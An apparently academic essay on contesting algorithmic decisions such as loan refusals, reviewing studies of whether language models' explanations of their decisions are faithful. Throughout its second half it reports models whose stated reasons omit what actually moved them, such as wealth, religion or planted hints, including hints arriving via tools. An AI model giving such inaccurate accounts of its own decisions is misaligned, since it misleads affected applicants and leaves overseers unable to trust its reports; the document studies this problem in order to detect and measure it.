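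Her remaining option is to produce a relevant fact that the system didn't use, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *overruling evidence*. Perhaps she has paid her rent on time for eight years, but the models have no field for rent. Her refusal could then be wrong once her rent payments are considered, even if it is correct on the details the models use. Since none of the models can calculate the effect, she has to persuade the lender that the payments lift her above 0.80. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of algorithmic decisions in public services, suggests that systems could request more information when a case is close to the boundary, as hers is at 0.78. Explanations could also identify the information an applicant should put in context for an appeal.

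Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of extra evidence with a proof that, for ideal predictors, it never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This result holds at a decision threshold of 0.50 but can fail at 0.80. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment and has 200 applicants who look identical, of whom 170 would repay. It approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then splits the applicants into 100 with a 95 per cent chance of repaying and 100 with a 75 per cent chance, so the lender refuses the second group. It now makes 5 bad loans and turns away 75 people who would have repaid, for a total of 80 mistakes instead of 30.

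The lender may still be better off. A threshold of 0.80 makes financial sense if one default costs as much as losing four good customers, and with those costs the lender's losses fall from 120 to 95. So more evidence helps the lender on average if the threshold reflects its real costs, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people the lender wrongly refuses. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that more information always makes decisions more accurate, though it is no objection to letting her submit her rent records.

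### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about single counterfactuals, but they distinguish information sufficient to overturn a decision from information sufficient to trigger a review. For contestability, they require only enough information to show a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues ask instead what would justify a reversal, and this difference explains much of the apparent disagreement. The German applicant's strange counterfactual cannot show that the refusal was wrong, but it might reasonably lead someone to check it.

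Counterfactuals are most useful when the complaint is discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change would tell him about the experience. But the counterfactual about race gives him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, whether or not the model predicted his performance accurately. The argument about nearby errors doesn't apply to this complaint, because Kenji objects to what the decision depended on.

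Even then, someone has to find the right counterfactual. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Changing one characteristic at a time would miss the problem, so someone has to test combinations too. The number of combinations grows exponentially, from 31 for five prohibited characteristics with one alternative each to 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones.

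Other complaints depend on information that the system lacks. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation says that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. This sounds sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual is useful to him only because he knows about his illness and understands the connection.

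For plain errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which is simpler and more reliable than giving them a counterfactual. Their invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, would discover a wrong debt ratio if the bank happened to tell her what ratio would have been low enough, but the bank could just as easily give her a counterfactual about something else. For a person in Aisha's position, the kind of counterfactual that the EU's top court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* would be a poor substitute for seeing the data.

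Huang and Grote would keep counterfactuals but let the affected person put a limited number of her own questions to the model. She could then test several suspicions, and the decision-maker could no longer choose all the answers she sees. They would also give her background information, such as an extended *model card*. A model card is a short document on a model's performance, and the extended version could also list the features the model relies on most. Finally, they would provide case-workers who know the law, the statistics and previous disputes, because people often don't realise which of their circumstances matter. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes work in this direction, an interface designed with social counsellors to help them understand and contest a welfare fraud detection system.

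Letting applicants query a model raises objections about cost and privacy. Enough queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, so queries have to be limited, but any limit makes an applicant more likely to miss the question that would have helped her. People who know how a model works can also adjust their applications to suit it, which Huang and Grote expect to favour those who are already privileged. They leave open how much cost is tolerable.

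Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a limit of 50 queries, run on the version of the model that made the decision. Stewart estimates that standard checks for protected characteristics would use 10 to 15 of them. In the simple calculation above, 50 queries would cover every combination of five characteristics, but not the 63 combinations of six. That seems enough for an applicant to test a specific suspicion, but not to rule out discrimination altogether.

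Stewart argues that people need evidence more than explanations, and supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it in 1 of 11. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost. These results can't show that access caused the wins, because lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and courts may be more likely to order disclosure in strong cases, as Stewart acknowledges. One researcher did all the coding, and in borderline cases counted a challenger as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. The worked example is a better argument for Stewart's position, because the applicant could not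 learn her score with the right income from any description of model A, however clear.

### Objecting to the rule itself

All the evidence in the worked example concerns whether the lender followed its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and a decision-maker will find it hard to reject an argument based on principles it already accepts. They deliberately leave out applicants who think the principles themselves are wrong. They also recognise that an accurate estimate can reflect past discrimination in the data, so a decision could be epistemically correct and still unfair.

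She might object to the threshold, for instance. If the lender justifies it on financial grounds, she could ask whether a default really costs it four times as much as losing a good customer, but her own file doesn't contain that information. Selbst and Barocas would require organisations to document the choices behind a model, including its purpose, the constraints they faced and how they use its output. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 per cent, while a credit union has staff review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent. A predatory lender could use an equally accurate prediction to find people in underserved areas and charge them more. People can object to that practice without knowing how the model works.

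For four years, the Australian government used its "robo-debt" system to match welfare payments with tax returns and automatically raise debts against recipients. In its letters, it pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they did. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned some of the debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using it. It conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action. A recipient who checked every number in the letter could still have missed the main problem, which was that the government had shifted the burden of proof.

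Explanations can therefore be inadequate if they describe only how a system reached its result. Schmude et al. (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, distinguish these descriptive explanations from normative ones, which give the norms and reasons governing a system's use. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people need normative explanations too, because these shape whether people accept a decision or contest it. This is a position paper that doesn't test what people do with the information, but recipients can hardly dispute a rule that the letter doesn't state.

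### What the explainer needs before it writes

A language model cannot work out most of this information from an application and a refusal. If its instructions call for a complete letter, it may fill the gaps with something plausible. Before it writes an explanation that someone could use to contest a decision, the decision-maker has to give it:

- the decision, its date, and the rule or model version that produced it, or, if an official decided, the official's own reasons as written down before the model drafted anything;
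- the personal data that went into the decision, with the source of each item, so that the applicant can find a wrong income or a debt she has repaid;
- her score and the threshold, or each condition she failed if the system uses fixed rules;
- the results of actual reruns for any counterfactual in the letter, and instructions for requesting reruns with corrected data or questions of her own;
- for a trained model, the number of comparable models the decision-maker checked, how it chose them and how many would have approved her, with a fresh count if she corrects her data;
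- a list of the kinds of information the system considers, so that she can see what it left out, and the address for sending further evidence;
- the policy behind the decision, including the reasons for the threshold and the name of the body that set it;
- the deadline for a challenge, the person or office with the power to reverse the decision, and any case-worker or adviser who can help her prepare.

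## Testing a model's explanation of its own decision

If a language model makes the decision itself, the organization using it has no threshold or list of failed conditions to put in the letter. An auditor can still test the model's explanation by experiment, because a claim about why the model refused someone implies something about how it would decide a different application.

Before changing anything, the auditor should run the same application many times. A model that approves it in 60 runs out of 100 will often give different decisions on two runs by chance, and an auditor who changed one word between those runs could mistake the difference for an effect of the edit. The better experiments guard against this with repeated runs and control edits that should not affect the decision.

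### Changing a fact and looking for it in the explanation

An auditor can start by swapping a fact that might be influencing the decision and checking whether the model's explanations mention it. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

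Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. They showed that a hint planted in a question, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answer even when its written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues also used planted hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. As Cheah, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Chen and colleagues counted only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it mattered, would therefore get a perfect score.

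Later models differ widely in how often they mention a hint. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), GPT-5.2 acknowledged hints 2.0 per cent of the time without prompting, and Qwen3-235B did so 57.1 per cent of the time. Every model acknowledged all the hints when explicitly told to, but a model can list the hints in its prompt without indicating which ones affected its answer. An explanation that omits a hint can also be accurate if the hint made no difference, as may have happened in the 36 per cent of the study's responses where the model answered correctly and didn't report the hint.

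Mentioning a cue can even be a sign that the model did not follow it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested four small open models with an appeal to authority that named a wrong answer. The cue made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, yet three of them credited it in under 2 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. One model, Qwen3-8B, mentioned the cue in 3 per cent of the cases where it followed it and in 17 per cent of the cases where it resisted, apparently to disagree with it.

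How information reaches the model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All 15 were more likely to follow a cue without mentioning it when the cue came through a software tool than when the user supplied it, by 3 to 21 percentage points. A lender's model might well fetch a credit report through a tool, so an auditor who edits only the applicant's own statement could underestimate how often the model relies on information it doesn't mention.

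Ordinary details of an application can have the same effect as artificial, planted hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped between the two versions of an application.

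Their procedure doesn't require anyone to guess the biases in advance. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter. It then writes instructions for adding and removing each factor, which produce two versions of every application. The model under test decides both versions. If a factor has no effect, refusals should turn into approvals about as often as approvals turn into refusals. The researchers report a factor when the imbalance is statistically significant and the tested model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

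In the loan task, five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Effects this small change few decisions, but a person refused because she wrote informally would receive a letter about her debts and have no reason to suspect that her tone mattered. The procedure is fairly sensitive, detecting 85 per cent of the biases that the researchers planted by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants. It can still miss factors that nobody proposes, and a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended detail. It also does not test whether the debts mentioned in the letter affected the decision.

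### Comparing effects with mentions

To check the stated reasons as well as the missing ones, the auditor has to measure every factor in the application. Matton and colleagues do this with two scores for each *concept*, meaning a piece of information such as the applicant's age or income. The *causal effect* measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′ of concept C, of D(P′ ‖ P)

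Here x is the original application, P is the distribution of the model's answers to it, and P′ is the distribution after C changes to c′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. It is defined as D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y)/P(y)], summed over the possible answers y. If a model approves the original application 50 per cent of the time and the changed one 80 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

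The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and altered versions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 when the explanations cite influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. The models had to say which man was "generally incompetent" or answer that it was undetermined.

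| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The men's wealth strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answers. The plain correlation for GPT-4o is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method also draws on the other questions. Their score for GPT-3.5 is 0.72.

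GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, it frequently picked the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judging people when their social status is mentioned. GPT-3.5 scored better, but its fault was arguably more serious. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, it became more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent, and its explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason.

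Across 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models reliably, but the medical results show that the problem also occurs outside sensitive subjects. In a case about a young woman with an apparent eating disorder, her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer more than anything else, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it.

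The scores don't measure whether a concept helped or hurt the applicant. An explanation in which a long job history counts against an applicant would get full credit for mentioning job history, even if the model had counted it in her favour. The method also changes only one concept at a time. If, for example, high debts and a short time in the job are each enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone doesn't change the decision. Both therefore get an effect of zero, and a letter that truthfully gives both reasons looks unfaithful.

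### Supplying the fact that was missing

Refusals often complain that something is absent, such as proof of employment. The auditor can add the missing item and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models and questions about films and people. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ruled out one film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model now chose that film. An unrelated sentence of similar length, added in the same place, left the original choice unchanged. (The sentence about the death came from another film's profile and was false, but the test only asks whether filling the gap matters.)

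The main comparison covered three models and about 380 questions. In 25 of these, adding the missing fact that the explanation named moved the model to the option it had rejected, while adding an unrelated sentence did not. In 7, only the unrelated sentence moved it. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26, and the result remains significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons (p = 0.021). But the net difference is only 18 questions, or just under 5 per cent of the total, because in about 350 questions either both additions changed the model's choice or neither did.

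Rastogi had designed the experiment to detect whether adding the fact would also help an option the model never mentioned, as it should if the model is applying a general criterion. More cases went in that direction than against it (17 to 6), but the difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.24). Neither effect was significant in a second group of three models, which may have been too small to show one.

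The strongest result in the study was unrelated to the model's stated reason. In a version with six options, Rastogi attached the same irrelevant sentence to either the rejected candidate or one the model had not mentioned. The sentence moved the choice more when it was attached to the rejected candidate, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so any change might tip the choice towards it. An auditor who adds proof of employment to a borderline application and gets an approval should therefore also try adding an irrelevant document.

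About 32 per cent of the models' specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. This check doesn't require access to the model. An applicant whose letter says she gave no proof of employment can look at her own copy of what she submitted, and if the proof is there, she has a specific error to contest. The rate comes from small models answering encyclopaedia questions, so it doesn't estimate how often refusal letters make the same mistake. Rastogi cautions that even when adding the fact changes the choice, it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

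### Asking the model what would change its decision

When asked, a language model will readily explain its own decision with a counterfactual like the one the EU's top court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*. To test the counterfactual, the auditor makes the suggested change and resubmits the application in a fresh conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models, using simplified data on income, house prices and heart disease with two to four facts per case. For the income task, a model had to predict from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Age and education had only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could get the model's prediction for each one and find the smallest change that would flip that prediction.

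A counterfactual is *valid* if it really flips the decision and *minimal* if no smaller change would. The researchers measured any overshoot as an excess distance:

ED = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's suggestion, x* is the nearest case with the opposite result, and d is the distance between two cases, scaled to a maximum of 1. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns 3,000 a month but would approve her at 3,200. Telling her that it would have approved her at 10,000 is valid but useless. Telling her that 3,050 would have been enough is worse, because she could get a small raise, reapply and be refused again.

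The models made both mistakes. When asked for a counterfactual on the income data, they gave a valid one 97 per cent of the time on average, but usually overshot. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time on all three datasets, but overshot by an average of 16, 42 and 50 per cent of the possible range. When asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million, it often suggested the largest house in the data, with every feature at its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models' counterfactuals on the income data were valid only 36 per cent of the time. Across the three datasets, the models found the smallest change 15 per cent of the time on average. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had also found that models' predictions often don't match their own counterfactual reasoning.

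Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's task 50 times, and 91 per cent of its invalid suggestions failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. In 30 samples of reasoning, another model never tried to predict its own response to the altered case, and often wrote as if a different system would decide. Instructing it to predict its own response raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent.

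These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A decision-maker doesn't need to rely on that, because it can test the suggested change on the model before sending the letter and search for a smaller change that also alters the decision. Even a tested counterfactual shows only one way to get a different decision. An applicant who learns that an income of 3,200 would have been enough still doesn't know whether the model also penalised her for writing informally.

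### Using the explanation to predict other decisions

*Simulatability* is how well an observer given the explanation can predict what the model does in other cases. If a letter says that debts were decisive, a reader should be able to predict that the model would treat a similar applicant with lower debts more favourably. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a measurement. An observer, in their study another language model, sees one case and the answer to it, then predicts the answer to a related case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

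NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer predicts 80 of 100 related loan decisions correctly without the explanation and 86 with it. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so NSG = (0.86 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.30. If the observer had gone from 60 to 66, the same 6 points would give only 0.15. The score is also a net figure, so 0.30 doesn't show whether the explanation corrected 6 wrong predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 10 and spoiled 4 right ones.

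The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The related cases came from real datasets and differed in at most two facts, which avoids some of the odd combinations that invented edits produce. Explanations improved prediction for every model, with NSGs of 11 to 37 per cent. A perfect score was impossible because the models don't always give the same answer twice. Qwen3-32B scored 36 per cent, but even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored only 78 per cent.

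The paper calls an explanation *highly misleading* when it leads all five observer models to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 7 per cent of cases for frontier models and 15 per cent for the smallest model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

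The 7 per cent is a share of pairs of cases, not of letters that mislead their readers. The same explanation could mislead an observer about one related case and help with the next. Scores also varied by subject, from an average of 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes. The observers in the main study were models too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's behaviour better when its explanation stated a criterion that the model went on to apply, but persuasive explanations without such a criterion could distract them.

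### Why the tests can disagree

Explanations can help people predict a model's decisions and still omit one of the causes. For example, a model might decide loans mainly on debt but give a small advantage to applicants of certain religions, while its explanations mention only debt. These explanations would still help an observer predict most decisions, because most applicants differ in their finances. Omitting an effect of 3 or 4 percentage points would barely lower the prediction score, but a test that changed only the applicant's religion would reveal it. An applicant whose refusal depended on her religion needs this second test, because the prediction score reflects the model's usual behaviour.

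If high debts and a short job history are each enough for a refusal, the decision reverses only when both are changed. An auditor who changes both facts together can therefore recognise that a letter giving both reasons was truthful. But changing two facts at once makes it harder to tell which one caused the refusal, so the auditor may need to rerun the model three times, changing each fact alone and then both together.

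Tests based on hints also depend on the model being easy to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that they become less informative as models learn to ignore the hints, because an explanation can't conceal a hint's influence if the hint had none. A model's results may therefore improve because it resists hints better, even if its explanations are no better. The problem is less serious for the details that Arcuschin and colleagues vary, such as tone and language ability, because every real application contains them.

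Researchers also draw different conclusions about model size. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o when Matton and colleagues compared what affected a model's answers with what its explanations mentioned, whereas larger Qwen 3 models produced explanations that were more useful for prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single measure is enough for all tasks. A faithfulness score is therefore hard for an auditor to interpret without knowing which cases the tester changed and how.

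### Two readings of the results

On an optimistic reading, self-explanations are imperfect but contain information about how a model decides. The prediction results support this reading, and they held when the researchers used the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Models may also explain their own decisions better than other models can. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared each model's explanations with those of outside models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

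The same comparison also supports the sceptics. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and those from outside models scored 31.7 per cent, so a model that had no part in the decision provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The share was at least as high in the other families. Outside models may give accurate reasons because similar models use similar criteria, but most of the predictive value evidently doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself.

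In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that predicting a decision and writing a plausible rationale for it don't establish that a model has explained it. An account should be credited as an explanation only if it succeeds where a weaker rival would fail, such as a system that sees the outcome and then writes convincing reasons for it. Wang is writing about models that explain human decisions and treats faithfulness to a model's own computation as a separate question. But the comparison with a weaker rival is also useful for testing a model's explanation of its own decision, and on the prediction test the rival does nearly as well as the model's own explanation.

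*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason to doubt that the reasoning a model writes before it answers explains the answer. It compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The words have to help the person continue, but they need not record every step or mean what an onlooker thinks they mean. A program that computes 42 from the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs those numbers, but they don't explain how it calculates 42. It could even store each number with 10 added and subtract the 10 later.

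This is a good argument against assuming that readable reasoning records the computation. It doesn't show that such reasoning is uninformative, and the prediction results suggest that it is informative. A reader can learn which facts tend to matter from text that leaves out most of the calculation.

The CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data, and an average over thousands of cases can't show that her refusal letter gives one. The evidence is good enough for an auditor to use self-explanations as suggestions about what to test, but too weak for a lender to send one out unchecked as the reason for a refusal.

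### Training models to report what moved their decisions

Researchers have also tried to make the reports more accurate. To do this, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences whose true weights were known. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. One, Macbeth, was buying a flat and weighted five features, such as ceiling height and floor area. The weights were drawn at random from −100 to +100, and each character chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

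The models learned to choose as the characters would, and could partly report the weights they used. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for copies without the training, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This second round of training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

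A correlation of 0.74 still leaves almost half the variation in the real weights unexplained. The task was also simpler than assessing a loan application, since each choice depended on a sum of five factors with fixed weights. A lender's model might ignore a short job history unless the applicant's debts are high, which a list of weights can't express.

Cheah and colleagues trained models to mention a factor only when it had changed their answer. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and concludes that Jordan wanted to help. A faithful explanation should mention secrecy if inserting the word "secretly" changes the conclusion to wanting credit, and leave it out if the conclusion stays the same. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for mentioning factors that had changed its answer and for omitting those that hadn't. They then measured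 the correlation between a factor's being mentioned and its influence on the answer over a whole dataset. A model that mentions everything scores zero on this test.

For the two small models they trained, the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a type of question not in the training data. A simpler method, which taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had mattered, also reached about 0.66. But models trained this way still tended to leave the factor out when they explained their decisions, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. Training on inserted words carried over weakly to users' stated opinions, and in only one of the models.

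In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a much wider range of behaviour. Their system finds something unexpected that a model did in response to an ordinary prompt, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Trained on thousands of such experiments, the models learned to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This skill extended to new kinds of prompts and to planted hints.

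Training the models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a refusal letter contains, worked less well. A large Qwen model improved at acknowledging hints that had influenced it, from 59 to 68 per cent accuracy, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. After training, the models' explanations of other behaviour helped weak observers predict that behaviour but misled strong observers, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

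Karvonen and colleagues also found no evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for the model itself, but it used ordinary explanations from larger models, while Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no. They also tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, and none gave an observer an advantage over reading the conversation alone.

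For most disputed decisions, the decision-maker can run the experiment instead of relying on the model's self-knowledge. A full investigation in the study took 5 to 15 edits, with repeated runs of each, and cost about $1 to $2 in model fees. A lender could afford that for every challenged refusal. It should keep the measured results as well as any summary a model writes of them, because Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their system's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

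## Testing an explanation of a decision the model did not make

If a lender's fixed rules or classifier refused the application, an auditor can compare the letter with the system that made the decision. With fixed rules, the auditor can check more than whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar V used the comparison to find out how often people who act on a true reason would be refused again.

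### A true reason and a second refusal

In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Their net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules, either fact is enough to exclude them. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, received the rules and the application and attributed the refusal to the assets alone. It cited the right regulation, and the reason it gave was true. But if the family brings their assets under the limit and reapplies, they will be refused again because of the home.

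What the explanation lacks is *recourse validity*: some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. In symbols:

RV(e) = 1 if D(y) = allow for some case y that differs from x only in the facts Δ, and 0 otherwise

Here e is the explanation, x is the application, D is the set of rules, and Δ is the set of facts that e cites, except those that define the request. Without that exception, a student refused one kind of federal grant could "succeed" by applying for a different kind of aid.

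A *reason*, in this setting, is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal, given the request. Removing any fact from the set would leave the outcome open. The family has two reasons, the assets and the home. Arunkumar V's central proposition is that an explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason. (It assumes that the request isn't enough for a refusal by itself.)

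The first half of the proof covers an explanation that omits a reason entirely, as Gemma's omitted the home. If the family changes only the facts the explanation cites, the facts behind the omitted reason stay the same. Those facts are enough for a refusal, so no such change can overturn it.

If no change to the cited facts works, the uncited facts and the request must together be enough to force a refusal. We can remove facts other than the request from that set, one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still force the refusal. When we can remove no more, the remaining set is a reason, and it contains none of the cited facts. So an explanation that cites at least one fact from every reason cannot fail.

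This restates a known result in logic, and Arunkumar V claims no new theory. Anyone who has the rules can use the result to tell, before a model writes anything, when a single true reason will fail. Naming one reason never works if the reasons have no facts in common, but naming any one in full is enough if they all share a fact.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of their income or whose rent exceeds a third of it. An applicant who earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 on her debts and 1,200 in rent fails both rules. A letter that mentions only her debts and income is recourse-valid, because an income of 3,600 would satisfy both rules. But she may well pay off debts instead, and the lender would still refuse her because of her rent. Recourse validity requires only that some change would work, so it overstates how often people who follow an explanation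 succeed.

The same logic applies to someone who is disputing the facts. If a clerk overstated the family's assets, correcting the figure won't change the decision while the home still disqualifies them. But a letter meant to support a challenge has to include some facts that advice on what to change can leave out. For example, an applicant can't remove a lifetime entry on a sex-offender register, but can dispute it if the agency may have the wrong person's record.

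### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into code. Three govern American benefits (food assistance, public housing and federal student aid), and four control access to computer systems. Each set supplied 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with a single reason, for a total of 420. Twenty models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts. The basic prompt gave the request, the decision and the rules, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons.

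One of the 20 models, Qwen3-14B, listed the facts that each explanation, including those it had written itself, gave as reasons. The code then calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. As a check, Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the hand labels led to the same verdict for 95 per cent of them.

In six of the seven systems, at least 95 per cent of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough. The exception was a set of access rules modelled on GitHub. All the reasons in those rules involve the person's role, and each was enough on its own, as the proposition predicts. These percentages count each possible combination of facts once. Real applicants are not spread evenly over the combinations, so the figures can't show how many applicants have several reasons against them.

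On the refusals with several reasons, recourse validity under the basic prompt ran from 0.23 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.99 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It fell in every group of models as the reasons multiplied:

| Separate reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
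| 4 or more | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

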